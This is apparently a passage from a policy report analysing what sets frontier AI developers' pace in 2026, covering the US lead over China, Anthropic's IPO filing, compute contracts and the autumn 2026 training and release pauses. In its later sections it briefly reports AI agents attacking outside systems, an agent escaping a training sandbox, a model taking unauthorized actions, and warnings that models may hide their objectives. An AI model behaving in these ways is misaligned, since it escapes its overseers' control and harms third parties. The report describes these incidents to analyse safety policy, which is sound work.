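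The comparison with Gan's labs also shows a weakness in the argument, because controls on sales to China don't remove OpenAI or Google from Anthropic's race. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it might lose its lead over its American rivals even if America kept its lead over China. Amodei therefore wants a law or an agreement that covers all the American companies. He told ChinaTalk that opponents of safety legislation were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. Export controls would weaken that objection, but Congress would still have to pass the law.

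### How much delay a lead can buy

Let L be the American lead in months and d the length of an American delay. Slowing American companies may also slow Chinese ones that learn from their models, so let s be the share of the delay that carries over to China. The remaining lead is then

L − (1 − s) × d

and the longest delay that doesn't put China ahead is L/(1 − s). If s is zero, a six-month delay reduces a two-year lead to 18 months. With a lead of only four months, the same delay would put China two months ahead. If half the delay carried over, the four-month lead would shrink to one month but survive.

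AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that s is positive, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on if American companies slowed down. The same would be true of open-weight developers that copy a frontier company. Nobody has measured s well, and it could fall if Chinese companies came to rely more on their own research.

The two-year lead was hypothetical, and the real lead may have been much shorter even then. Adler notes that DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, about four months after OpenAI previewed it, although OpenAI may have had the model for some time before the preview.

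Democracies lead China by more in computing power than in AI models. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper on competition with China that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power because of innovation and export controls. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the paper cited a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would have 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet Chinese developers remained close to the frontier, partly by using smuggled chips and renting computing power in foreign data centers. Export controls that left those routes open would delay Chinese developers less than one would expect from the hardware figures.

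### Whether a lead also rewards racing

A company or country that is ahead may prefer to stay ahead or extend its lead, and Amodei has given a reason to do so. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes an essay in which he imagines a "unipolar world", where only the United States and its allies have the strongest models. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build smarter AI. If so, a leader that delayed by six months could lose far more than six months of advantage.

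Other leaders treat any slowdown as a threat to the American lead. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's warning that delaying American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. When asked about Amodei's proposal, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins".

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington introduced sweeping chip controls on China in October 2022 while promoting American companies' pursuit of artificial general intelligence. By Amodei's account, China had no company close to the frontier until DeepSeek joined the three to five American ones around the start of 2025. If a lead were enough to slow developers down, the American companies should have slowed soon after the controls began. But their leaders' calls to slow down came in September 2026, when the Chinese threat was greater.

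Amodei thinks a delay in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were then too weak to study usefully, and in 2025 he said that developers would keep going unless they saw very strong evidence of danger. On this view, a lead makes it possible for developers to delay, and evidence of danger gives them a reason to. That fits the timing better than the idea that a lead alone causes restraint. Because the evidence of danger had grown so much by 2026, we can't tell from that year's events how much the lead contributed.

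The race experiment slightly supports the skeptics, because a bigger lead made some players more likely to repeat an unsafe choice. However, the players could not use that lead to make a later round safer.

A larger lead might also make agreement with China harder. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, worries that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act, and cites a 2025 report that warned of moves against Taiwan or attempts to disrupt American AI development. So a lead could let the United States slow down alone for a while but make a lasting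 slowdown by both countries less likely.

Anthropic's commercial interest is another reason to be cautious about Amodei's argument. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Tighter export controls would weaken those competitors whether or not Anthropic ever used the extra time. They might also leave more chips for American developers, who could then scale up faster. Amodei's call to slow down is more credible than his call for export controls, because slowing down would go against his company's commercial interest.

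### Chip controls and model-weight security

Export controls protect a lead only if rivals can't obtain the finished model. Parekh reports that Amodei also wants action against the theft of model weights and against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Weight security is mostly the developer's job. Anthropic's framework lists it among the duties of AI companies, apart from its proposals for public defenses, and says that a model that is safe to release is not safe if someone can steal it. Preventing distillation is partly the developer's job and partly a public one. A developer can watch for suspicious customers, but Anthropic also wants a legal way for companies to share what they find with one another and the government.

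Chip controls and security for model weights affect a developer's pace differently. Strong chip controls make it easier for a developer to keep waiting. Weak weight security can force it to wait, and better security then lets it resume. Weak security was part of the reason OpenAI paused work on Astra in August. A developer that resumes training after securing its weights has responded to an improvement in its own safeguards, even if export controls made the delay easier.

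## Competition, investors and capability milestones as drivers of pace

Anthropic told investors in the documents for its stock market listing in November 2026 that its success depends largely on building the best frontier models, and that safety measures may slow it down compared with competitors. Investors can sue over these statements, which makes them better evidence of what drives the company's pace than its safety announcements.

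### What a securities filing can prove

On October 26, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, which an American company must submit before it first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the final version contained a false statement about something important, or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable too, so they also have a reason to check the text. A private company's blog post carries much less legal risk. Once a company is listed, investors can also sue over a misleading post, but they generally have to show that the company acted deliberately or recklessly.

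The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the government does not vouch for the filing's accuracy. The threat of lawsuits also makes some statements more informative than others. A company can be sued for hiding a risk but rarely for listing one that never materializes, so it has good reason to list everything. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, notes that sprawling lists of risks are common. Anthropic's is still unusually long, at about 69,800 words compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

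A warning that competition could hurt the business is therefore weak evidence by itself. Statements about past events and signed contracts are stronger evidence because they can be clearly false. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new model to better protect the weights from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) confirms that the company had already disclosed this in October. The delay shows that missing safeguards can slow scaling as well as release.

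Anthropic also warned that its safety measures could reduce revenue growth. That warning may make later delays easier, since shareholders who lose money when a model is late can't easily claim they weren't warned. But Anthropic also cautioned, in a passage Mills quotes, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A month later Anthropic announced a training delay of its own, so his claim that it would slow down only with the rest of the industry was too strong. Still, a delay of some weeks is far less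 than the industry-wide slowdown Amodei had called for.

Comparable documents from other developers are scarce. Parekh notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and that OpenAI is expected to do so in 2027. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its investors' returns depend on much more than the pace of AI.

### How much power investors have

Anthropic's new shareholders have little formal power to make the company move faster. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Shareholders who want faster releases can still complain or sell their stock.

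Shareholders who want more caution are in no better position. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they hold at least 10 percent of a certain class of votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

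The filing also describes a review before each release, in which an internal group called the Frontier Red Team studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the model, restrict access or withhold it. Sharma asks whether the company would still follow this process after missing a revenue target. He suggests that before approving a launch, boards have the finance chief calculate what a 90-day delay would cost, including continuing computing bills and the effect on staff pay.

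Investors' influence is therefore mostly indirect. If the share price falls, employees who hold stock become poorer and raising money becomes harder. The founders can resist this pressure longer than most chief executives, but they still have to pay for computing power.

### What a delay would cost

Anthropic's revenue figures allow a rough version of Sharma's exercise. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing, gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Revenue therefore grew about 144 percent from the first quarter to the second. Growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion.

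Mowshowitz attributes part of that slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with those of OpenAI and others. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, falling behind can hurt a developer within a few months. The harm can come quickly because customers who pay by usage can switch without cancelling anything, and about 83 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage charges.

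If a 90-day delay cost Anthropic all the growth it would otherwise have had, at the third quarter's rate, the company would lose about $7.6 billion of revenue in that quarter. That is about 6 percent of the $131 billion in cash it held before its listing, so it could survive the delay. This suggests that it hurries because it fears losing its position rather than because it would run out of money.

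How long a lead lasts matters more for that fear. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. At that rate, a six-week delay would use up about 8 to 15 percent of a lead, and a 90-day delay about 16 to 29 percent. PitchBook thinks Anthropic's business is better protected than those figures imply, because companies have built its coding tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to write and check software, and replacing it takes more work than selecting a different model.

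These estimates suggest that a rich company with loyal customers can withstand short delays, but that wealth and customer loyalty give much less protection to a developer that is already behind. Such a developer has fewer customers to keep, and waiting makes it harder to win new ones.

### Plans that changed because of a rival

OpenAI's response to Gemini 3 is the clearest case of a developer reacting to a competitor. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Thirteen days later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, as The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported. He moved people onto improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Verge had reported that the company moved the release up from later in December because of competition.

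OpenAI's account differed slightly. Fidji Simo, who ran its consumer products, told reporters that the code red had brought ChatGPT more resources but was not why the model came out that week. GPT-5.2 had been in development for months. Both accounts may be largely right. Nobody can train a frontier model from scratch in three weeks, but a rival can affect how many people work on the last stage and whether managers launch a nearly finished model now or a few weeks later.

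The code red also shows that a company can speed up one product by slowing down others. Someone who looked only at advertising or shopping agents would have wrongly concluded that Google's success had caused OpenAI to slow down.

In an older case, competition reportedly cut into safety work. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had nine days for testing and that executives wanted to launch before Google's event. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams. Neither newspaper attributed the rush to better defenses outside the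 company.

Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission, Musk v. OpenAI, has made some private emails public. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In December 2018, Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the company had no chance of staying relevant next to Google without far more money: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

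These emails are useful because they weren't written for the public. They show that rivalry with Google was a reason for founding OpenAI and later for expanding it. But each side in a lawsuit picks the documents that help its case, and we can't tell from emails written in 2015 and 2018 why a company chose a particular release date in 2026.

### Releases that come close together

Frontier developers often release models within days of one another. The table gives examples since November 2025, but it is incomplete, so it can't show how often this happens.

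| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| November 17, 2025 | xAI | Grok 4.1 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 |
| November 24, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| February 17, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| February 19, 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
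| March 5, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |
| June 26, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (limited preview) |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |

Three developers released models within a week in November 2025, two did so on the same day in February, and two more within three days later that month. Companies release models so often that many releases will coincide by chance, so these clusters don't prove that the developers were reacting to one another.

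Suppose that four developers each release six major models a year, on dates that have nothing to do with one another. For any one release, the three rivals make 18 others during the year. The chance that at least one of those falls within a week before or after it is

1 − e^(−18 × 15/365) ≈ 52%

So about half of all releases would fall close to a rival's release even if companies ignored each other. Shared circumstances would raise that figure. For example, companies may all avoid releasing models during the end-of-year holidays, or start training at about the same time because a new generation of chips has arrived.

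Same-day releases are harder to attribute to chance, but the dates still don't show which company was reacting to the other. One company may have sped up, or the other may have held a finished model until its rival moved. Holding a model back would also look like a reaction in the dates, but it would make the release later. The GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 cases are better evidence than the table because reporters had sources who knew the original plans.

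### Data centers ordered years in advance

Scaling depends on computing power that developers must order long before they use it. In October 2026, The Next Web reported Bloomberg's estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending. The total includes data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some items unrelated to AI.

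Anthropic buys much of its computing power from three of these companies. Huxiu values the agreements at about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments differ widely, probably because they include different kinds of contract and draw on different versions of the prospectus. Huxiu counts more than $530 billion in computing services and leases over eight to ten years, Mills gives $750 billion, and EconoTimes gives $900.9 billion for the version current when trading began.

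If Anthropic spread the largest of these figures evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue would come to about $67 billion over a full year. The company therefore has to keep growing just to pay for what it has already ordered, on top of its other costs. Some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can cut back quickly. If the company failed to meet some obligations, it could also default on others and lose access to computing power.

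These contracts matter for risk compensation because companies sign them years in advance. A developer that orders a data center in 2026 for use in 2029 can't know how well hospitals will have patched their software by then, or whether DNA suppliers will be screening their orders. In Trammell's model, a developer that has to commit before outsiders do their safety work can't respond to that work. Long contracts are a partial commitment of this kind. The developer couldn't get much extra computing power in 2029 if defenses were better, and it would still have to pay its bills if they were weak.

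The commitment is only partial because a contract sets how much computing power the developer has but leaves it free to decide how to use it. The developer could shift computing power from training new models to serving customers or safety research, or it could train a model and not release it. But it has to pay for the chips even if they sit idle, and a new model that attracts customers helps cover the cost. These fixed costs therefore give it a reason to release models even when nobody at the company has become less worried about the danger.

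Defenses could still affect scaling through companies' forecasts. A company that expects weak defenses to lead to a disaster, and then to a ban on large models, has reason to order fewer data centers. If it expects governments to build strong defenses, it can sign longer contracts with more confidence. This would be risk compensation based on a forecast, and it would be almost impossible to detect because the response would come years before the defenses did. Expected demand and fear of falling behind explain the size of data center commitments at least as easily.

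### Reaching the next milestone

A developer with no rivals and no impatient investors would still need some rule for when to release a model. A common-sense one is to release it once it is clearly better than the last. Let G be the improvement that justifies a new release, g the monthly progress that human researchers make, and a the factor by which AI tools speed them up. The time between releases is then

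T = G/(a × g)

With invented numbers, if G is 12 points on some test and researchers gain 3 points a month, a new model is ready every four months. If AI tools double the rate of progress, a new model is ready every two months. The developer speeds up without changing its attitude to risk, and society's defenses aren't in the formula. They can affect the release date only if the developer would otherwise have held back the finished model.

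Shorter intervals also put pressure on testing. A six-week safety review takes up about three-eighths of a four-month interval but about three-quarters of a two-month one. A company can relieve some of this pressure by reviewing one model while it trains the next, but managers waiting for a finished model will still notice the review more when intervals are shorter.

Anthropic's filing is direct evidence that AI tools already do some of this work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. If the automated safety research is good, safeguards could be ready sooner too. But Anthropic warned that misaligned models could undermine that research, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as models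 get better at hiding their objectives.

It is less certain how much automation has shortened the interval. In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its own progress from AI, according to Decrypt. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in its organization. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in Google's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements may refer to different periods or different kinds of help. In both, the causes of faster progress were inside the company.

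Capability milestones can also slow a developer down. A company has more reason to release a stronger model, but at certain capability levels it must finish more safety work first. OpenAI had to meet stricter requirements for Astra because the model might have crossed a threshold for hacking ability, and Anthropic's commitments to delay apply once a model can automate enough research.

### When caution pays

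*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the company announced a training delay on November 30. The rise suggests that investors care about more than speed, but one morning's trading is weak evidence that they like caution. Weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have attracted buyers, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

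The listing is somewhat better evidence. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to pay less for its stock. By November, Anthropic had disclosed that duty, the earlier training delay and the possibility of slower growth. Its IPO still raised $81 billion, which Ortutay calls the largest on record, and according to EconoTimes the stock opened 34 percent above the offering price of $83. Investors may have bought mainly for the revenue growth and tolerated the rest. At a minimum, a public commitment to safety did not keep Anthropic from raising a great deal of money.

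The US government has penalized Anthropic both for a release it considered careless and for restricting how customers use its models. In June, it forced the company to withdraw Fable 5 over a weakness in its safeguards, which cost Anthropic almost three weeks of sales. In February, President Trump had said he was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. The government did not, however, penalize Anthropic in this dispute for releasing models slowly.

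Customers also have mixed interests in safeguards. They want a model that won't damage their systems, and a business that depends on Claude could suffer if the government withdrew it again. But some safeguards inconvenience them. Mowshowitz, for example, lists the data retention that came with Fable 5 among Anthropic's third-quarter difficulties.

Insurance could in principle link a developer's costs to society's defenses. A fire insurer charges less for a building near a fire station, and an insurer of AI companies might charge less for a release once hospitals had patched their software. The developer would then have a financial reason to release more as defenses improved. But such coverage may not be available for the worst risks. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able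 to either.

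## The slowdowns of autumn 2026 and the reasons given for them

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly slowed parts of their work, although customers, investors and rivals all gave them reasons to hurry. Both called this pacing, which means slowing capability progress, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. They attributed the delays to dangerous models and unfinished safeguards. Neither said it was waiting for better-patched software, stricter DNA screening or larger vaccine stockpiles.

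### What employees asked for in July

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that capabilities might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control them, because the leading companies could be close to automating AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

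They wanted a government involved because competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". People inside the companies are well placed to observe this pressure, though they may find it easier to blame rivals than their own managers. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some work without an agreement, so competition doesn't prevent every unilateral delay, though it may keep such delays short.

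A few signatories were concerned about society's readiness for AI. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for", and Stephanie Chan of Google feared it might outpace the ability of societies and states to adapt. These concerns come close to treating weak societal defenses as a reason to slow down, but the joint statement doesn't specify how ready society would have to be before developers could speed up again.

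The two companies had recently disagreed about who should decide. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

### Amodei's argument for more time

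In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to its task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

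Both reasons are about how dangerous the models are, but the second also depends on outside defenses. A swarm would hijack fewer computers if more owners had patched theirs. Much better software security would therefore weaken one of Amodei's reasons for slowing down.

He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the alignment of the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, he argues, can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and researchers used that time to improve alignment.

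This matches a feature of Gan's model, in which waiting is worthwhile only if the labs learn something in the meantime. A developer that reasons like Amodei will slow down when danger is high and it would learn something useful during the delay. If danger rises but research has stalled, the developer has less reason to wait.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
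- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Only the first step was within Anthropic's power. It doesn't slow anything down by itself, but it would let outsiders confirm that a company claiming to have paused had done so.

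### Pauses after the summer's incidents

OpenAI slowed Astra on August 7 to comply with its Preparedness Framework, which required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Later in August, OpenAI went beyond the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI had also put its largest planned run of this kind on hold because it first wanted smaller runs to show that its safeguards worked and to provide more evidence that its models were aligned.

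According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic similarly paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models involved were deliberately running without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

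In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Altman was by then talking about slowing down together with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that he had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Three days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks. He thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, a reason that has as much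 to do with reputation as with danger.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

Press accounts of Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, disagree about what Anthropic had delayed. Ortutay reported a delay in training, as did Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Eadicicco reported a pause in releases. Johnson (2026) reported a six-week delay to a public release in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

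In his essay, Amodei describes the pretraining delay and the release pause as separate decisions. He writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In another passage, which Johnson quotes, Amodei says the company "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and limited internal use of one model.

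| What Anthropic slowed | Part of its pace | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | Scaling | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Release | Until misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Internal use | Not stated | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |
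| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Internal use, and through it scaling | 14 days after training | A first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

The first two rows must concern different models, because the paused launches involved models that Anthropic had been preparing to sell, and a model that has not begun pretraining is far from release.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed training because it had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than it could then meet. He said the delay did not follow an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from model-building teams to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than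 100 others, including several senior leaders.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence could become relative to people. As Constantin summarizes it, AI labs would agree on capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

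To compare models, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to each of the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Eight days earlier, Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's internal perplexity scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Lower scores are better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the scores told competitors more about the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

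Perplexity may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. It tracks progress in pretraining, but OpenAI's August pause was in reinforcement learning, which could make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also cannot reflect how much harm a model could do, because that depends partly on the defenses against it.

The clause about human abilities matters more for risk compensation. If the rule let AI be at most m times as capable as people, the limit would rise by 10 percent when people became 10 percent more capable. Developers could then go further because society had become stronger, which would make risk compensation a matter of policy. But greater human ability is not the same as better defenses against harm. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and much of that monitoring happens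 inside AI companies.

OpenAI's proposal does not yet restrain anyone. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

### How the reasons divide

From August to November, the two companies made eight decisions to slow down for which they gave reasons. Four are in the table above. The others are OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, its August measures on reinforcement learning, Anthropic's summer training pause and OpenAI's September pause. A decision can count in more than one row of the next table.

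| Kind of reason | Decisions, out of 8 | What the companies cited |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the model | 5 | Hacking ability, unauthorized actions, an escape, AI that speeds up AI research |
| Developer safeguards | 7 | Security, monitoring, alignment, misuse classifiers, a sandbox that failed |
| Societal defenses | 0 | |
| Rivals | 0 | Twice a cost of waiting, never a reason to wait |
| Government | 1 | The 14-day wait as a trial of a rule that Amodei wants in law |

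The first row counts only specific dangers. In the other three cases, Anthropic referred to frontier or more capable models in general. The September pause counts in the second row because a containment failure prompted it. Drawing these lines differently would change the totals slightly, but no reasonable choice would change the zero for societal defenses.

The companies seem to become more cautious when they perceive more risk in their own models. Four of the eight decisions came soon after an incident or an alarming test result. OpenAI also matched its restrictions to the danger, applying its strictest security to Astra and to work on hacking, and letting some lower-risk research resume earlier. This pattern fits Trammell's conjecture that restraint would grow with danger. The companies may also have been responding to bad publicity, since the worst incidents became public. The November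 training delay is harder to explain that way because, by Amodei's account, no incident caused it.

The stated reasons for the slowdowns don't mention outside defenses, partly because of the kind of danger involved. A hospital's patches can't stop a model from escaping a sandbox at OpenAI, or a thief from copying Anthropic's weights, so those delays are weak evidence of how the companies would respond to safer software. The pause in releases is a better test, because the harm from misuse depends heavily on how well protected the victims are. Even in that case, Anthropic made the restart depend on its own classifiers, the same kind of condition it had set for releasing a Mythos-class model in June.

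Competition affected how long the delays were more than whether they happened. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic, acting alone, delayed pretraining by only about six weeks. He wants a coordinated slowdown because it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The race models predict roughly this gap, although a year-long delay would also be costly for a developer with no rivals.

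### What the delays cost

Anthropic's pause in releases is the clearest case of restraint that changed what a developer did, because Amodei says the pause delayed some launches. The company apparently had models it wanted to sell and no government order stopping it. Amodei gave no dates, so the delay could be a few days or several months.

The pretraining delay is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would now use its computing power to refine them. In that case, some of the delay might have happened anyway.

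Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using a public pause as cover for racing ahead, somebody would probably expose it. The company's outside evaluators, who Johnson says come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, might also notice. Even if the delay is real, Anthropic can use the chips for other work, so the delay costs it the difference between what pretraining would have earned and the value of that work.

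The 14-day wait costs less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the old model speeds up research by a factor a₁ and the new one by a₂, a wait of w days delays progress by

w × (1 − a₁/a₂)

If the new model makes research 25 percent faster than the old one, a 14-day wait delays research by 2.8 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days. The rule therefore slows research most when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. With a 25 percent gain, that would delay research by 12 to 18 days.

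OpenAI's losses are also uncertain. The company said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how large they were. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. If computing power were the only limit on a project, ten weeks of work would take twelve. That delay would recur with every project for as long as OpenAI kept the monitoring, whereas a two-week pause happens once.

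A shortage of computing power may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause in September. Siddiqui reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If OpenAI could move chips from training to customers, a pause would relieve that shortage. The shortage didn't necessarily cause the pause, and an escaped agent is a good reason to stop. But the shortage makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI was giving up something valuable for safety.

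The staff transfers are in some ways more convincing evidence of a slowdown than the pauses. A company can announce a delay that fits its existing schedule, but moving senior people out of model building indefinitely slows later models too. Neither company has published enough to show by how much.

### Whether the steps are too small

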